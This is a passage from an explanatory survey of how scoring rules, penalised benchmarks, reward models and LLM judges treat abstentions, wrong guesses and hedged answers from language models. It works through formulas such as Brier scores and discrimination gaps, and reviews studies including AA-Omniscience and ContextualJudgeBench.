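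Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the scoring rule in the prompt, a format called an open rubric in the 2026 version of their paper. The 2025 version's prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident and sets the penalty for a mistake at $t/(1-t)$ points. The penalty is 1 for $t = 0.5$, 3 for $t = 0.75$ and 9 for $t = 0.9$. (The paper prints 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its formula gives 3.) *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the wording of the 2026 version, which gives $t$ points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both versions set the confidence threshold for answering at $t$.

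Some exams state their penalties in the instructions, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for doing the same with models. First, a single model can adapt to each threshold $t$ if the rule is stated. If the rule is hidden, no imperfect model can be best under both heavy and light penalties, because cautious models do well under heavy penalties and bold ones under light penalties. Second, graders can check whether a model adapts by comparing its correct and wrong answers as $t$ changes.

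### Scoring stated confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can give an answer with a probability that it is correct. The Brier score for such a forecast is

$$(c-y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a model names a city and states 70% confidence. It scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the city is right and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it is wrong. If the true chance is also 70%, the expected score is $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Stating 90% would raise it to 0.25, and so would stating 50%. In general the expected score is

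$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when $c = p$, so the only best forecast is the true probability. A rule with this property is called strictly proper. The simple distance between $c$ and $y$ is not strictly proper. In the same example, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected distance of 0.42, while claiming certainty reduces it to 0.30.

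The Brier score is closely related to open rubrics. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence $c$ exceeds the threshold, and a grader averages its scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving $t$ points for abstaining. The average is

$$\frac{1+y}{2} - \frac{(c-y)^2}{2}$$

so a better Brier score means a better average across thresholds. An open rubric tests the model's confidence at one threshold, and the Brier score tests it at all of them.

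Ravikumar proposes reporting a proper score alongside the penalised score, because a model can abstain often and still be badly calibrated. He warns that a Brier score computed only on the questions a model chose to answer reflects a sample the model selected. A model that attempts only easy questions will look better calibrated than one that attempts them all, and a model that never answers has no Brier score. The scores are therefore comparable only between models that attempt similar shares of the questions.

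### The chance of error and the state of the evidence

Penalties and proper scores both depend on the probability that an answer is wrong, not on whether the evidence settles the question. An answer can be likely to be wrong even when the evidence settles the question, or likely to be right when it does not.

The answer key might still say "Blue" after the deciding sentence is removed from the passage about Jon's bicycle. If red and blue are equally likely, a guess earns an average of 0.5 under accuracy grading, 0 with $\lambda = 1$ and −1 with $\lambda = 3$, so abstaining scores better than guessing when the penalty is 3. But if the local shop sells nine blue bicycles for every red one, "Blue" has a 90% chance of being right and an expected score of 0.6 with $\lambda = 3$. The rule then rewards answering, even though the passage still allows both colours.

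Conversely, a long puzzle may give enough information to determine the colour of every bicycle, even though a model has only a 60% chance of reasoning correctly to the end. With $\lambda = 3$, abstaining has a higher expected score than answering. The rule gives zero both to "I don't know", which would be honest for that model, and to "This cannot be determined", which would be false.

For an evaluator, the choice of answer key matters more than the size of the penalty. The table shows the points each response receives.

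| Response | Full passage, key "Blue" | Sentence removed, key still "Blue" | Sentence removed, key "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | 1 | 1 | $-\lambda$ |
| "Red" | $-\lambda$ | $-\lambda$ | $-\lambda$ |
| "This cannot be determined" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the key is still "Blue" for the shortened passage, the rule scores "Blue" above abstention on both versions, whatever the penalty. It fails the paired test and discourages guessing only by penalizing wrong guesses. If the key for the shortened passage is "cannot be determined", the rule scores abstention above "Blue" on that version, as the test requires. This is true even with $\lambda = 0$, so plain accuracy grading can pass the paired test if the key marks underdetermined questions correctly. This is consistent with the argument of Kalai and colleagues, because they define a grader as giving every abstention zero, which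 excludes such a key.

A correct key still leaves a reason to guess when the model merely lacks knowledge. Suppose a model puts the chance that its best answer is correct at $p$ and the chance that the question is underdetermined at $q$. Abstaining now earns $q$ on average, so answering pays when

$$p > \frac{q+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer whenever $p$, the probability that its answer is correct, exceeds $q$, the probability that the question is underdetermined. If it is certain that a question has an answer, $q$ is 0 and even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer raises the threshold to 0.5 for that question, and to 0.65 for a question with a 30% chance of being underdetermined. A test that covers both missing evidence and missing knowledge therefore needs an answer key that credits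 abstention when the evidence is insufficient, and a penalty that discourages guessing when the model doesn't know the answer.

Ravikumar recommends that benchmarks start now with questions that no model could answer, such as the current time in a named village when the model has no access to a clock. He considers it an open problem to label questions whose answer depends on what a model has learned. Training methods such as Reinforced Hesitation also base rewards on the same three outcomes (correct, wrong and abstained).

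### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric works only if models act on it. Moon reports that in the *Nature* version's case study, four frontier models abstained more as $t$ rose, but at $t = 0.75$ and $t = 0.9$ all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Moon's own study, from November 2026, tested how smaller models respond to the rule. It used twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of their training. On 500 factual questions with the rule stated at $t = 0.75$, they abstained 20% of the time on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the equivalent penalty for an error from 1 to 9, so the rule calls for more abstention. Instead, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line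 and by 5.5 points without it.

The models already abstained on 93% of questions at $t = 0.5$ with the extra line, so they had little room to abstain more. But abstention also rose little, by at most 3.4 points, in four other models that had abstained on only 38 to 66% of questions.

The models might have ignored the threshold because they estimated their own accuracy poorly. To check, Moon showed them a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it. A model told "70%" should give the answer at $t = 0.5$ and withhold it at $t = 0.9$. The twelve versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some also relied partly on their own assessment of the answer, so the test does not fully isolate the failure to apply the rule.

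Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert the response into a calibrated probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded $t$. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at $t = 0.5$ to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But the method depends on suitable labelled questions. It scored lower than always abstaining at $t = 0.75$ when it was calibrated on one dataset and applied to another with less familiar facts.

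Moon also trained one model to follow stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. A request to keep replies short raised its answer rate at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold $t$ rose, but the same request undid its abstention too.

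The *Nature* case study suggests that frontier models may follow thresholds better. But in Moon's study, one line about the format of the reply changed the abstention rate by 71 points, which is good reason not to treat a high rate as evidence of good judgment. All the questions in that study had known answers, so it concerns missing knowledge rather than missing evidence. A model trained on missing evidence could be sensitive to the same wording, so paired tests need to keep the prompt's format fixed.

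### Frontier models under a penalised score

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. The benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), asks models 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, and a model that always abstains scores 0. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at launch, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

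Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on it with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Of the questions Gemini 4 Carbon did not get right, it answered only 11% wrongly. Together with its score, this implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

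These figures make it possible to estimate how the two models would score under other penalties, in points per hundred questions.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads under accuracy grading, but with a penalty of 9 for wrong answers, it scores far below a model that always abstains. These estimates assume each model's answers stay the same, but either model might have abstained more if the prompt had stated a heavier penalty.

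A rise in accuracy can hide a change in guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5 on the original questions in September. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The two changes cancelled out, so the penalised score stayed level. With a penalty of 3, the older model would have scored slightly higher. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the benchmark's accuracy measure, which has no penalty for guessing.

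The share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly is also misleading by itself. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard showed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that knows little can get such a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

Artificial Analysis designs its questions to be unambiguous, so a high score is evidence that a model knows the limits of its knowledge, but not that it would notice when a passage is missing a sentence. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in the September test, but it abstained on over a third of the answerable questions in the Arctic study, which listed abstention among the options. The two tests cover different subjects, so the wording of that option may explain only part of the difference.

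### Objections to penalised grading

Any particular penalty is somewhat arbitrary, because a wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that a stated threshold allows objective grading even if it was chosen at random. Ravikumar proposes publishing scores across a range of thresholds, so that users can see the ranking at the threshold that suits them. The estimates for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 show why a range is more informative than a single number.

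A heavier penalty can also put a model that never answers at the top of the leaderboard. Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA and found that, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, all of them scored lower than a model that always abstains. The best was right on 47.0% of the questions it attempted, just short of the 50% needed to break even. He argues that constant abstention wins only when no model is accurate enough to be worth consulting at that penalty. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but a model trained with that penalty might still learn to abstain on every question.

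Ravikumar wants leaderboards to show abstention rates beside accuracy to expose such models. Two models may both be right on 85% of the questions they attempt, while one abstains on 5% of all questions and the other on 40%. He would also break down both abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty by language and social group. An overall abstention rate doesn't show whether a model abstains more on medical questions in Swahili because it is less competent in Swahili, which is appropriate, or abstains more even on questions it could answer as well as the English ones.

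Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem, because a penalty for wrong answers multiplies their effect. Ravikumar cites a review that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If each error caused a correct answer to lose points, a perfect model would average 0.94 under accuracy grading but only 0.35 with a penalty of 9. In the virology questions the error rate was 57%, so even with a penalty of 1, a perfect model would do better to abstain. Ravikumar treats clean labels as a precondition for his proposal. This precondition is hard to meet for underdetermined questions, because careful annotators often reject items that builders believed were unanswerable.

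Developers might also improve abstention without changing any benchmark. Ravikumar takes this objection most seriously and concedes that training for honesty has already helped, but he argues that the problem persists, citing reasoning models' weaker abstention on AbstentionBench. He would no longer claim that benchmark reform is necessary if training alone brought the remaining errors below 10% on a test of questions that can't be answered from the available information.

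The rise in AA-Omniscience scores somewhat supports the objection, since models improved within a year while many popular tests still counted only correct answers. But Artificial Analysis also included the penalised score in its main index, which gave developers a reason to reduce guessing. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise came from better training and how much from a better incentive.

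Penalised grading also sorts every response into correct, wrong or abstained. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy", because some errors are more serious than others and a response can express doubt, leave out a detail or ask a question. They defend it as better than grading responses only as right or wrong. Ravikumar limits his proposal to questions with short, checkable answers and leaves long responses and conversations as an open problem. For those, developers rely mostly on reward models and judges, whose penalty for an error is not written down.

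## How reward models and judges compare an abstention with an answer

Researchers can calculate whether a fixed rule scores answering or abstaining higher, but for reward models and judges they have to measure the preference by presenting pairs of responses and counting the choices. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Context Matter?* with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs for testing evaluators of answers based on supplied text. Each pair comes with a request and a context, and one of the two responses is labelled as better.

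The labels follow a fixed grading order. If one response abstains and the other answers, the answer is better when the context contains the information, and the abstention is better when it doesn't, however detailed and fluent the answer is. If both responses answer, the better one is more faithful, meaning that the context better supports what it states. Completeness matters only between equally faithful responses, and conciseness only between equally complete ones. The MT-Bench instructions have no step for comparing an abstention with an answer.

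Two of the benchmark's eight parts, or splits, test the choice between answering and abstaining, with 250 pairs of responses each. One question in the answerable split asks how to add a line break to a cell in Excel for Mac. The context lists several keyboard shortcuts, and the better response repeats them. The worse one abstains on the grounds that the context doesn't cover different versions of Excel and macOS. One question in the unanswerable split asks how many feet lower New Hampshire's largest lake sits than Lake Kanasatka. The context describes both lakes but doesn't give their elevations. The better response points this out, while the worse one gives elevations of about 504 and 510 feet and answers 6 feet.

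### What judges choose

A judge reads both responses together, and its choice can depend on which comes first. Xu and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and counted a judge as right only if it chose the better response both times. They call this measure consistent accuracy. A judge that picks at random scores 25% on average, because it is right half the time in each run, and a judge that always picks the first response scores 0.

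| Judge | Answerable split | Unanswerable split |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% |
| o3-mini | 95.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6% | 32.4% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 82.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.6% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 43.2% |

SFRJudge and Skywork-Critic were fine-tuned for judging, while the others are general models prompted to act as judges. o1, the best judge on the benchmark overall, almost always chose the answer when the context supported it, but it consistently chose the abstention in less than half of the cases that called for one. SFRJudge-70B, the best of the specialised judges, did so in less than a third.

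Xu and colleagues suspect that these results reflect a general bias towards concrete, substantive responses. Missing instructions do not explain them, because the prompt told every judge that a faithful response to an insufficient context should say so and refuse to answer. Judges also tend to favour longer responses, but length does not explain the results either, because the abstentions in the unanswerable split average 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the answers 63.

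Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read six judges' explanations and decide whether each correct choice rested on the right criterion. Correct choices between an answer and an abstention usually did, but correct choices about completeness and conciseness often did not.

Taking a majority vote over ten runs of one judge, or over three different judges, made little difference on the benchmark. Reasoning training helped more. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.6% on the answerable split and 50.4% on the unanswerable one, compared with 71.6% and 42.4% for the ordinary version. On AbstentionBench, however, a similar distilled model was worse at abstaining than the model it was built from. Training that makes a model more inclined to guess therefore does not necessarily make it worse at judging other models' guesses.

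### Whether the evidence changes the choice

The discrimination gap is the rate at which an evaluator prefers abstention on unanswerable items minus the rate on answerable items. It is easiest to calculate for reward models because they score each response separately, so the order of the responses has no effect and chance is 50%.

Let $A$ be a reward model's percentage accuracy on the answerable split and $U$ its accuracy on the unanswerable split. Whenever it gets an answerable pair wrong, it has scored the abstention higher. It therefore prefers abstention in $100 - A$ per cent of answerable pairs and $U$ per cent of unanswerable pairs, which gives

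$$\text{gap} = U - (100 - A) = A + U - 100$$

Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, in *RAGferee*, a paper on training evaluators for document-based answers, ran four existing reward models on the benchmark.

| Reward model | $A$ | $U$ | Prefers abstention, answerable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-v0.2-8B | 92.8% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 0.8 |
| Skywork-v0.2-27B | 88.8% | 23.2% | 11.2% | 12.0 |
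| InternLM2-7B | 78.8% | 12.4% | 21.2% | −8.8 |
| InternLM2-20B | 84.4% | 31.2% | 15.6% | 15.6 |

Skywork-v0.2-8B preferred the abstention in 20 of the 250 unanswerable pairs and 18 of the 250 answerable ones, so whether the evidence was sufficient barely affected its choice. A nearly constant preference for answers would be enough to produce its 92.8% accuracy on the answerable split. The average of its two accuracies is 50.4%, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

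The two larger models responded to the context somewhat, though both still preferred the unsupported answer in more than two-thirds of the unanswerable pairs. InternLM2-7B preferred abstention more often when the context contained the answer than when it didn't. For comparison, Xu and colleagues ran MiniCheck, a tool built to detect unsupported claims, and it had a similar problem. It chose correctly in 93.6% of the answerable pairs but 20.4% of the unanswerable ones, so it preferred abstention only 14 points more often when the context lacked the answer. This may be because such a tool looks for text that supports each statement, and a passage rarely contains text about what it leaves out.

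The gap depends only on which response scores higher. Skywork-v0.2-8B might still penalise abstentions less severely when the evidence is missing, in which case adding a fixed bonus to every abstention's score could make that difference affect which response scores higher. Accuracy figures can't show whether the penalties differ, because they leave out the size of each score difference.

The formula does not carry over directly to consistent accuracy. A judge that gets an answerable pair wrong may have chosen the abstention both times, or its choice may have switched with the order. The formula treats both cases as a preference for abstention. A judge that picks at random would get $25 + 25 - 100 = -50$, although its true gap is zero. To correct this, let $s_A$ and $s_U$ be the percentages of answerable and unanswerable pairs on which the choice switches, and count each switch as half a choice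 for abstention. Then

$$\text{gap} = A + U - 100 + \frac{s_A + s_U}{2}$$

A random judge switches on half the pairs in each split, which adds 50 and brings its gap back to zero.

Xu and colleagues report switching only as averages over splits or over judges, so the exact gap for a particular judge is unknown. The simple formula still gives a minimum, because the added term cannot be negative. This minimum is 44.4 points for o1, 20.0 for SFRJudge-70B and −28.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, the last of which is too low to be informative. On these figures, o1's choice depends a good deal on which split a pair comes from, but it still favors answering. Skywork-v0.2-8B also favors answering, and its choices barely differ between splits.

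Coman and colleagues note that Skywork-v0.2-8B scores 8.0% on the unanswerable split, far below the 43.2% of its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The 43.2% is a consistent accuracy, which counts a pair only if the model chose correctly in both orders, so measuring both models the same way could widen the gap but not narrow it. Averaged over both orders, Llama-3.1-8B chose the abstention in at least 43.2% of unanswerable pairs, and in as many as 71.6% if its choice changed with the order in all the remaining pairs.

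*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* reports 2026 scores for small open models, again with a 50% chance level. Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.8% on answerable pairs and 20.0% on unanswerable ones. This means it chose the answer over the abstention in 81.8% of answerable pairs and 80.0% of unanswerable ones, a gap of 1.8 points. SFRJudge-8B scored 56.8% and 50.0%, which gives a gap of 6.8 points. Skywork-Reward-8B chose the abstention in only 2.0% of the unanswerable pairs.

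These scores come from a test portion with about 50 pairs in each split, so a gap could easily be off by 15 points. Qwen3.5-9B is also a general model, and its score for a response is the summed log-probability of the response's tokens, which favours short responses. The results suggest that the bias persists in newer small models, but they don't cover the strongest current judges, and o1 is now an old model.

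### Changing the instructions

Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt that gave each judge only the criterion that mattered for the split, instead of the full grading order. For both refusal splits, the criterion was that a response correctly refuses if the context lacks sufficient information.

| Judge | Full order: answerable / unanswerable | Refusal criterion: answerable / unanswerable |
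|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% / 43.2% | 0.0% / 93.6% |
| Selene-8B | 74.4% / 26.4% | 8.4% / 88.4% |
| SFRJudge-8B | 70.8% / 22.0% | 32.0% / 46.8% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 50.0% / 42.0% | 69.2% / 5.6% |
| o1 | 96.0% / 48.4% | 94.8% / 47.2% |

The new prompt made Llama-3.1-8B prefer abstentions whether or not the question was answerable, so the more than doubling of its accuracy on the unanswerable split is misleading on its own. Selene-8B similarly switched from mostly choosing answers to mostly choosing abstentions. With the same prompt, the Self-taught-evaluator shifted toward answers, and o1 barely changed.

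Mentioning refusal changed the small judges' overall preference between abstaining and answering far more than it improved their comparison of the question with the context. A developer who adds a line about abstention to a judge's prompt also needs to check the answerable cases.

### Different questions in each split

Ideally, a paired test changes only the evidence that determines whether the question can be answered. The two refusal splits in ContextualJudgeBench differ in other ways too, because they come from different datasets. The answerable questions come from LFRQA, a collection of long answers based on retrieved documents, and the unanswerable ones come from FaithEval, a test of whether models keep to their context. The contexts average 1,444 tokens in the answerable split and 418 in the unanswerable one. An evaluator could therefore show a large gap between the splits by preferring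 answers after long contexts and abstentions after short ones, without checking whether any evidence was missing.

This weakens the case that o1's gap of at least 44.4 points reflects attention to the evidence. Nothing indicates that o1 used such a shortcut, and the explanations that GPT-4o checked suggest that other judges did not, but the two splits alone cannot rule it out. Context length is less of a concern as a source of difficulty, because Xu and colleagues found that most judges did worse as contexts grew longer, which should have lowered the answerable scores.

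The answers in the two splits also came from different sources. Those in the answerable split came from LFRQA, while Xu and colleagues had a model write those in the unanswerable split and forbade it to say that it didn't know. A language model wrote the abstentions in both splits from the same prompt, which told it to name specific missing information and avoid generic phrases such as "I don't know". In the answerable split, the model had to invent a gap in a sufficient context, so some abstentions are far-fetched, like the complaint about versions of Excel. An evaluator might score these abstentions lower for that reason, or score the LFRQA answers higher because of their style.

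There is some evidence that style alone does not separate the splits. Four reward models that Coman and colleagues trained without retrieved text had gaps between −12.8 and 8.0 points on the benchmark. However, those models were not trained on pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, so they could not have learned its style.

The same differences could also hide some sensitivity to evidence if the answers in the unanswerable split happen to be more attractive. Some of those answers are true. For example, one question asks what "mTOR" stands for, but the context is a summary of a study of the hormone ghrelin that never mentions mTOR. The response labelled as worse correctly expands it as "mechanistic target of rapamycin". The abstention labelled as better mentions the same phrase while explaining what the context leaves out.

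Choosing the correct expansion is a mistake only if answers have to come from the context, a rule stated in the judges' prompt. Xu and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to make an existing reward model score responses by a particular criterion. Some of Skywork-v0.2-8B's apparent errors may therefore reflect a preference for correct answers from memory. That preference would be reasonable in ordinary conversation, but it makes the model a poor evaluator for systems that must rely on supplied documents.

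The legal benchmark in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* comes closer to a paired test because it provides both sufficient and insufficient contexts for the same questions. ContextualJudgeBench's questions don't match across splits, so nobody can count how often an evaluator gets both versions of a question right.

### A test with no answerable questions

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier test of 1,485 pairs, including a subset on abstention. For that subset, Jin and colleagues selected questions from three datasets whose retrieved documents lacked the information needed for an answer. Across the benchmark, 24 language models wrote the responses and four commercial models rated them. Jin and colleagues then paired responses whose average ratings differed by one to two points. On a sample of 50 abstention pairs, the labels had a correlation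 of 0.84 with a human annotator's.

The 45 evaluators that Jin and colleagues tested look much better on the abstention pairs. The best two, both reward models with 70 billion parameters, chose the preferred response in 84.8% of these pairs. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Skywork-v0.2-8B 70.5%. Jin and colleagues averaged judges' accuracy over both orders of the responses, so chance is 50% for every evaluator.

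Skywork-v0.2-8B scored 70.5% on one set of unanswerable questions and 8.0% on another, probably in large part because of how the pairs were made. Every unanswerable pair in ContextualJudgeBench pits an abstention against an answer from a model that was instructed to answer. In RAG-RewardBench, the preferred response is the one that several language models rated higher, so it is likely to have other qualities that reward models score highly. A score on unanswerable questions therefore depends heavily on which abstentions and answers the test contains.

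Coman and colleagues tested how much the documents mattered by removing them. Across all of RAG-RewardBench, the accuracy of the four general reward models fell by only 3 to 5 points. They concluded that the benchmark may measure general preferences about responses more than the use of evidence. They had a reason to look for such a flaw, since their own reward models did worse on the benchmark than the general ones. But if the documents decided most of the labels, removing them would probably have lowered accuracy more.

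In their run, removing the documents lowered Skywork-v0.2-8B's score on the abstention subset from 74.7% to 72.4%. This result is harder to interpret than the overall one because a question with insufficient documents is still unanswerable from the supplied text when the documents are removed. A good evaluator would therefore keep choosing the abstention.

The more serious limitation is that the subset has no answerable questions, so even the best score of 84.8% cannot show that an evaluator responds to evidence.

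### How preference data can produce the bias

Fine-tuning a model as a judge seems to strengthen its preference for answers over abstentions. Xu and colleagues used the same prompt and measure to compare two judges with Llama-3.1-8B, the model both were built from. On the answerable split, accuracy rose from 28.0% for Llama-3.1-8B to 70.8% for SFRJudge-8B and 74.4% for Selene-8B. On the unanswerable split, it fell from 43.2% to 22.0% and 26.4%, respectively. The changes at 70 billion parameters were in the same direction but smaller.

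Xu and colleagues suggest that the judges' training data contained no examples of justified refusal because its creators assumed that every response tries to satisfy the user's request. Coman and colleagues give a similar explanation for the specialised judges' scores. Both groups inferred this from the results without counting the refusals in the training data, but the explanation is plausible given how reward models learn.

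Consider the pairs in a training set that offer an abstention and an answer, and suppose that the abstention is the chosen response in a fraction $f$ of them. A reward model could ignore the context and give every such pair the same score difference $d$, the abstention's score minus the answer's. Under the standard training formula, it fits the data best when $\sigma(d) = f$, or

$$d = \ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

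If abstentions win 2% of the time, $d$ is about −3.9, and the reward model ranks 98% of these pairs correctly without using the context. If they never win, $d$ keeps falling during training, and no pair teaches the model to compare the question with the passage.

The training loss shows how weak that reason is. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. With $f = 0.02$, the constant preference has an average loss of 0.098, so learning to tell sufficient from insufficient contexts perfectly would reduce the average loss by at most 0.098. With $f = 0.5$, the constant preference has an average loss of 0.693, so the same ability would reduce it by about seven times as much.

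Training on refusals of harmful requests probably doesn't teach a reward model to judge whether a passage contains enough evidence to answer, because the model can learn to judge those refusals from the request alone. In the general harmlessness subset of RAG-RewardBench, which covers harmful requests and attempts to extract private information, Skywork-v0.2-8B chose the preferred response in 79.3% of pairs. A general bias against refusals is therefore unlikely to explain its low score on ContextualJudgeBench.

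If missing examples cause the bias, adding pairs in which a justified abstention wins should reduce it. But if abstentions won 98% of the pairs, the reward model could fit the training set just as easily with a constant preference for abstaining, now of about +3.9. Training forces the model to use the context only if abstentions win some pairs and lose others, and nothing but the evidence predicts which.

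## How reward models and judges treat hedged answers

A model can also give a definite answer while expressing doubt, as in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the bicycle is blue." This hedged answer still commits to blue, so how an evaluator treats it is a separate question from whether the evaluator favors answering or abstaining. Hedges affect whether users rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people saw only the opening words of an assistant's answers to trivia questions and decided whether to rely on them. After a hedge, about 90% chose to look up the answer instead. Nearly 90% relied on plain openings such as "The answer is", about as many as relied on emphatic ones, so people read an answer without a hedge as a confident one.

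### How a hedge should change the score

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose an ordering for reward models that are capable of the task in question. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ an added expression of uncertainty. The scores should then satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

An evaluator should score a correct answer at least as high without a hedge as with one, because a needless hedge makes the user check something that was right. One might object that this rewards bluffing, since a lucky guess stated with confidence can score higher than the same guess marked as a guess.

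The middle step is hard to dispute, because both answers carry the same hedge and only one is right.

A wrong answer should score at least as high with a hedge as without one, because the hedge warns the user. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) supports this. Hedging exactly the turns where the AI was wrong reduced people's acceptance of those errors from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on correct turns. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, 69% of which fell on errors, had no significant effect. The benefit seems to depend on placing hedges accurately, and scoring wrong answers this way might encourage a model to hedge everything.

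A small calculation answers both objections in part. Suppose the four responses score 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct. Stating it directly earns $3p$ on average, and hedging it earns $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$, so hedging pays only when $p$ is below 0.5. More generally, let $a$ be the cost of hedging a correct answer and $b$ the gain from hedging a wrong one. If at least one of them is above zero, hedging pays when

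$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

A lucky bluff still earns the top score, but bluffing lowers the average score when $p$ is low, and so does hedging every answer when $p$ is high. This is a coarse version of scoring stated confidence. The ordering requires only that $a$ and $b$ are not negative, so it does not fix the threshold. Both can even be zero, in which case the policy gains nothing by hedging in the right places.

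The ordering leaves out abstention, but an honesty rubric for judges in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rubric gives 1 to a confident and entirely wrong answer, 2 to an unconfident and entirely wrong one, and 3 to "I don't know".

### What evaluators do with hedges

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The table shows how often each reward model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer on MMLU, one of the four sets. It also shows how much less accurately each model chose correct answers over wrong ones when the correct answer was hedged, averaged over all four sets.

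| Reward model | Preferred the hedged wrong answer (MMLU) | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 27.1 points |

Across the four datasets combined, all five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, though AllenAI-Llama-8B did the opposite on PlausibleQA. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Skywork-Llama-8B showed this bias even though it led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues ran the test.

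Some judges also mark down hedged answers, even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a response to mark as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly but only 73.7% when they expressed doubt. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Llama-3-70B's fell by only 3 points, and GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. Human graders were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

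Judges' bias against expressions of doubt can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% when GPT-4o's answers contained phrases of doubt. The judges tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so current judges may do better.

By that study's standard, an ideal judge ignores hedges. This suits a grader that checks answers against a key, because a hedge doesn't make an answer less correct, but it suits a training reward less well, because the policy would have no reason to hedge a doubtful answer.

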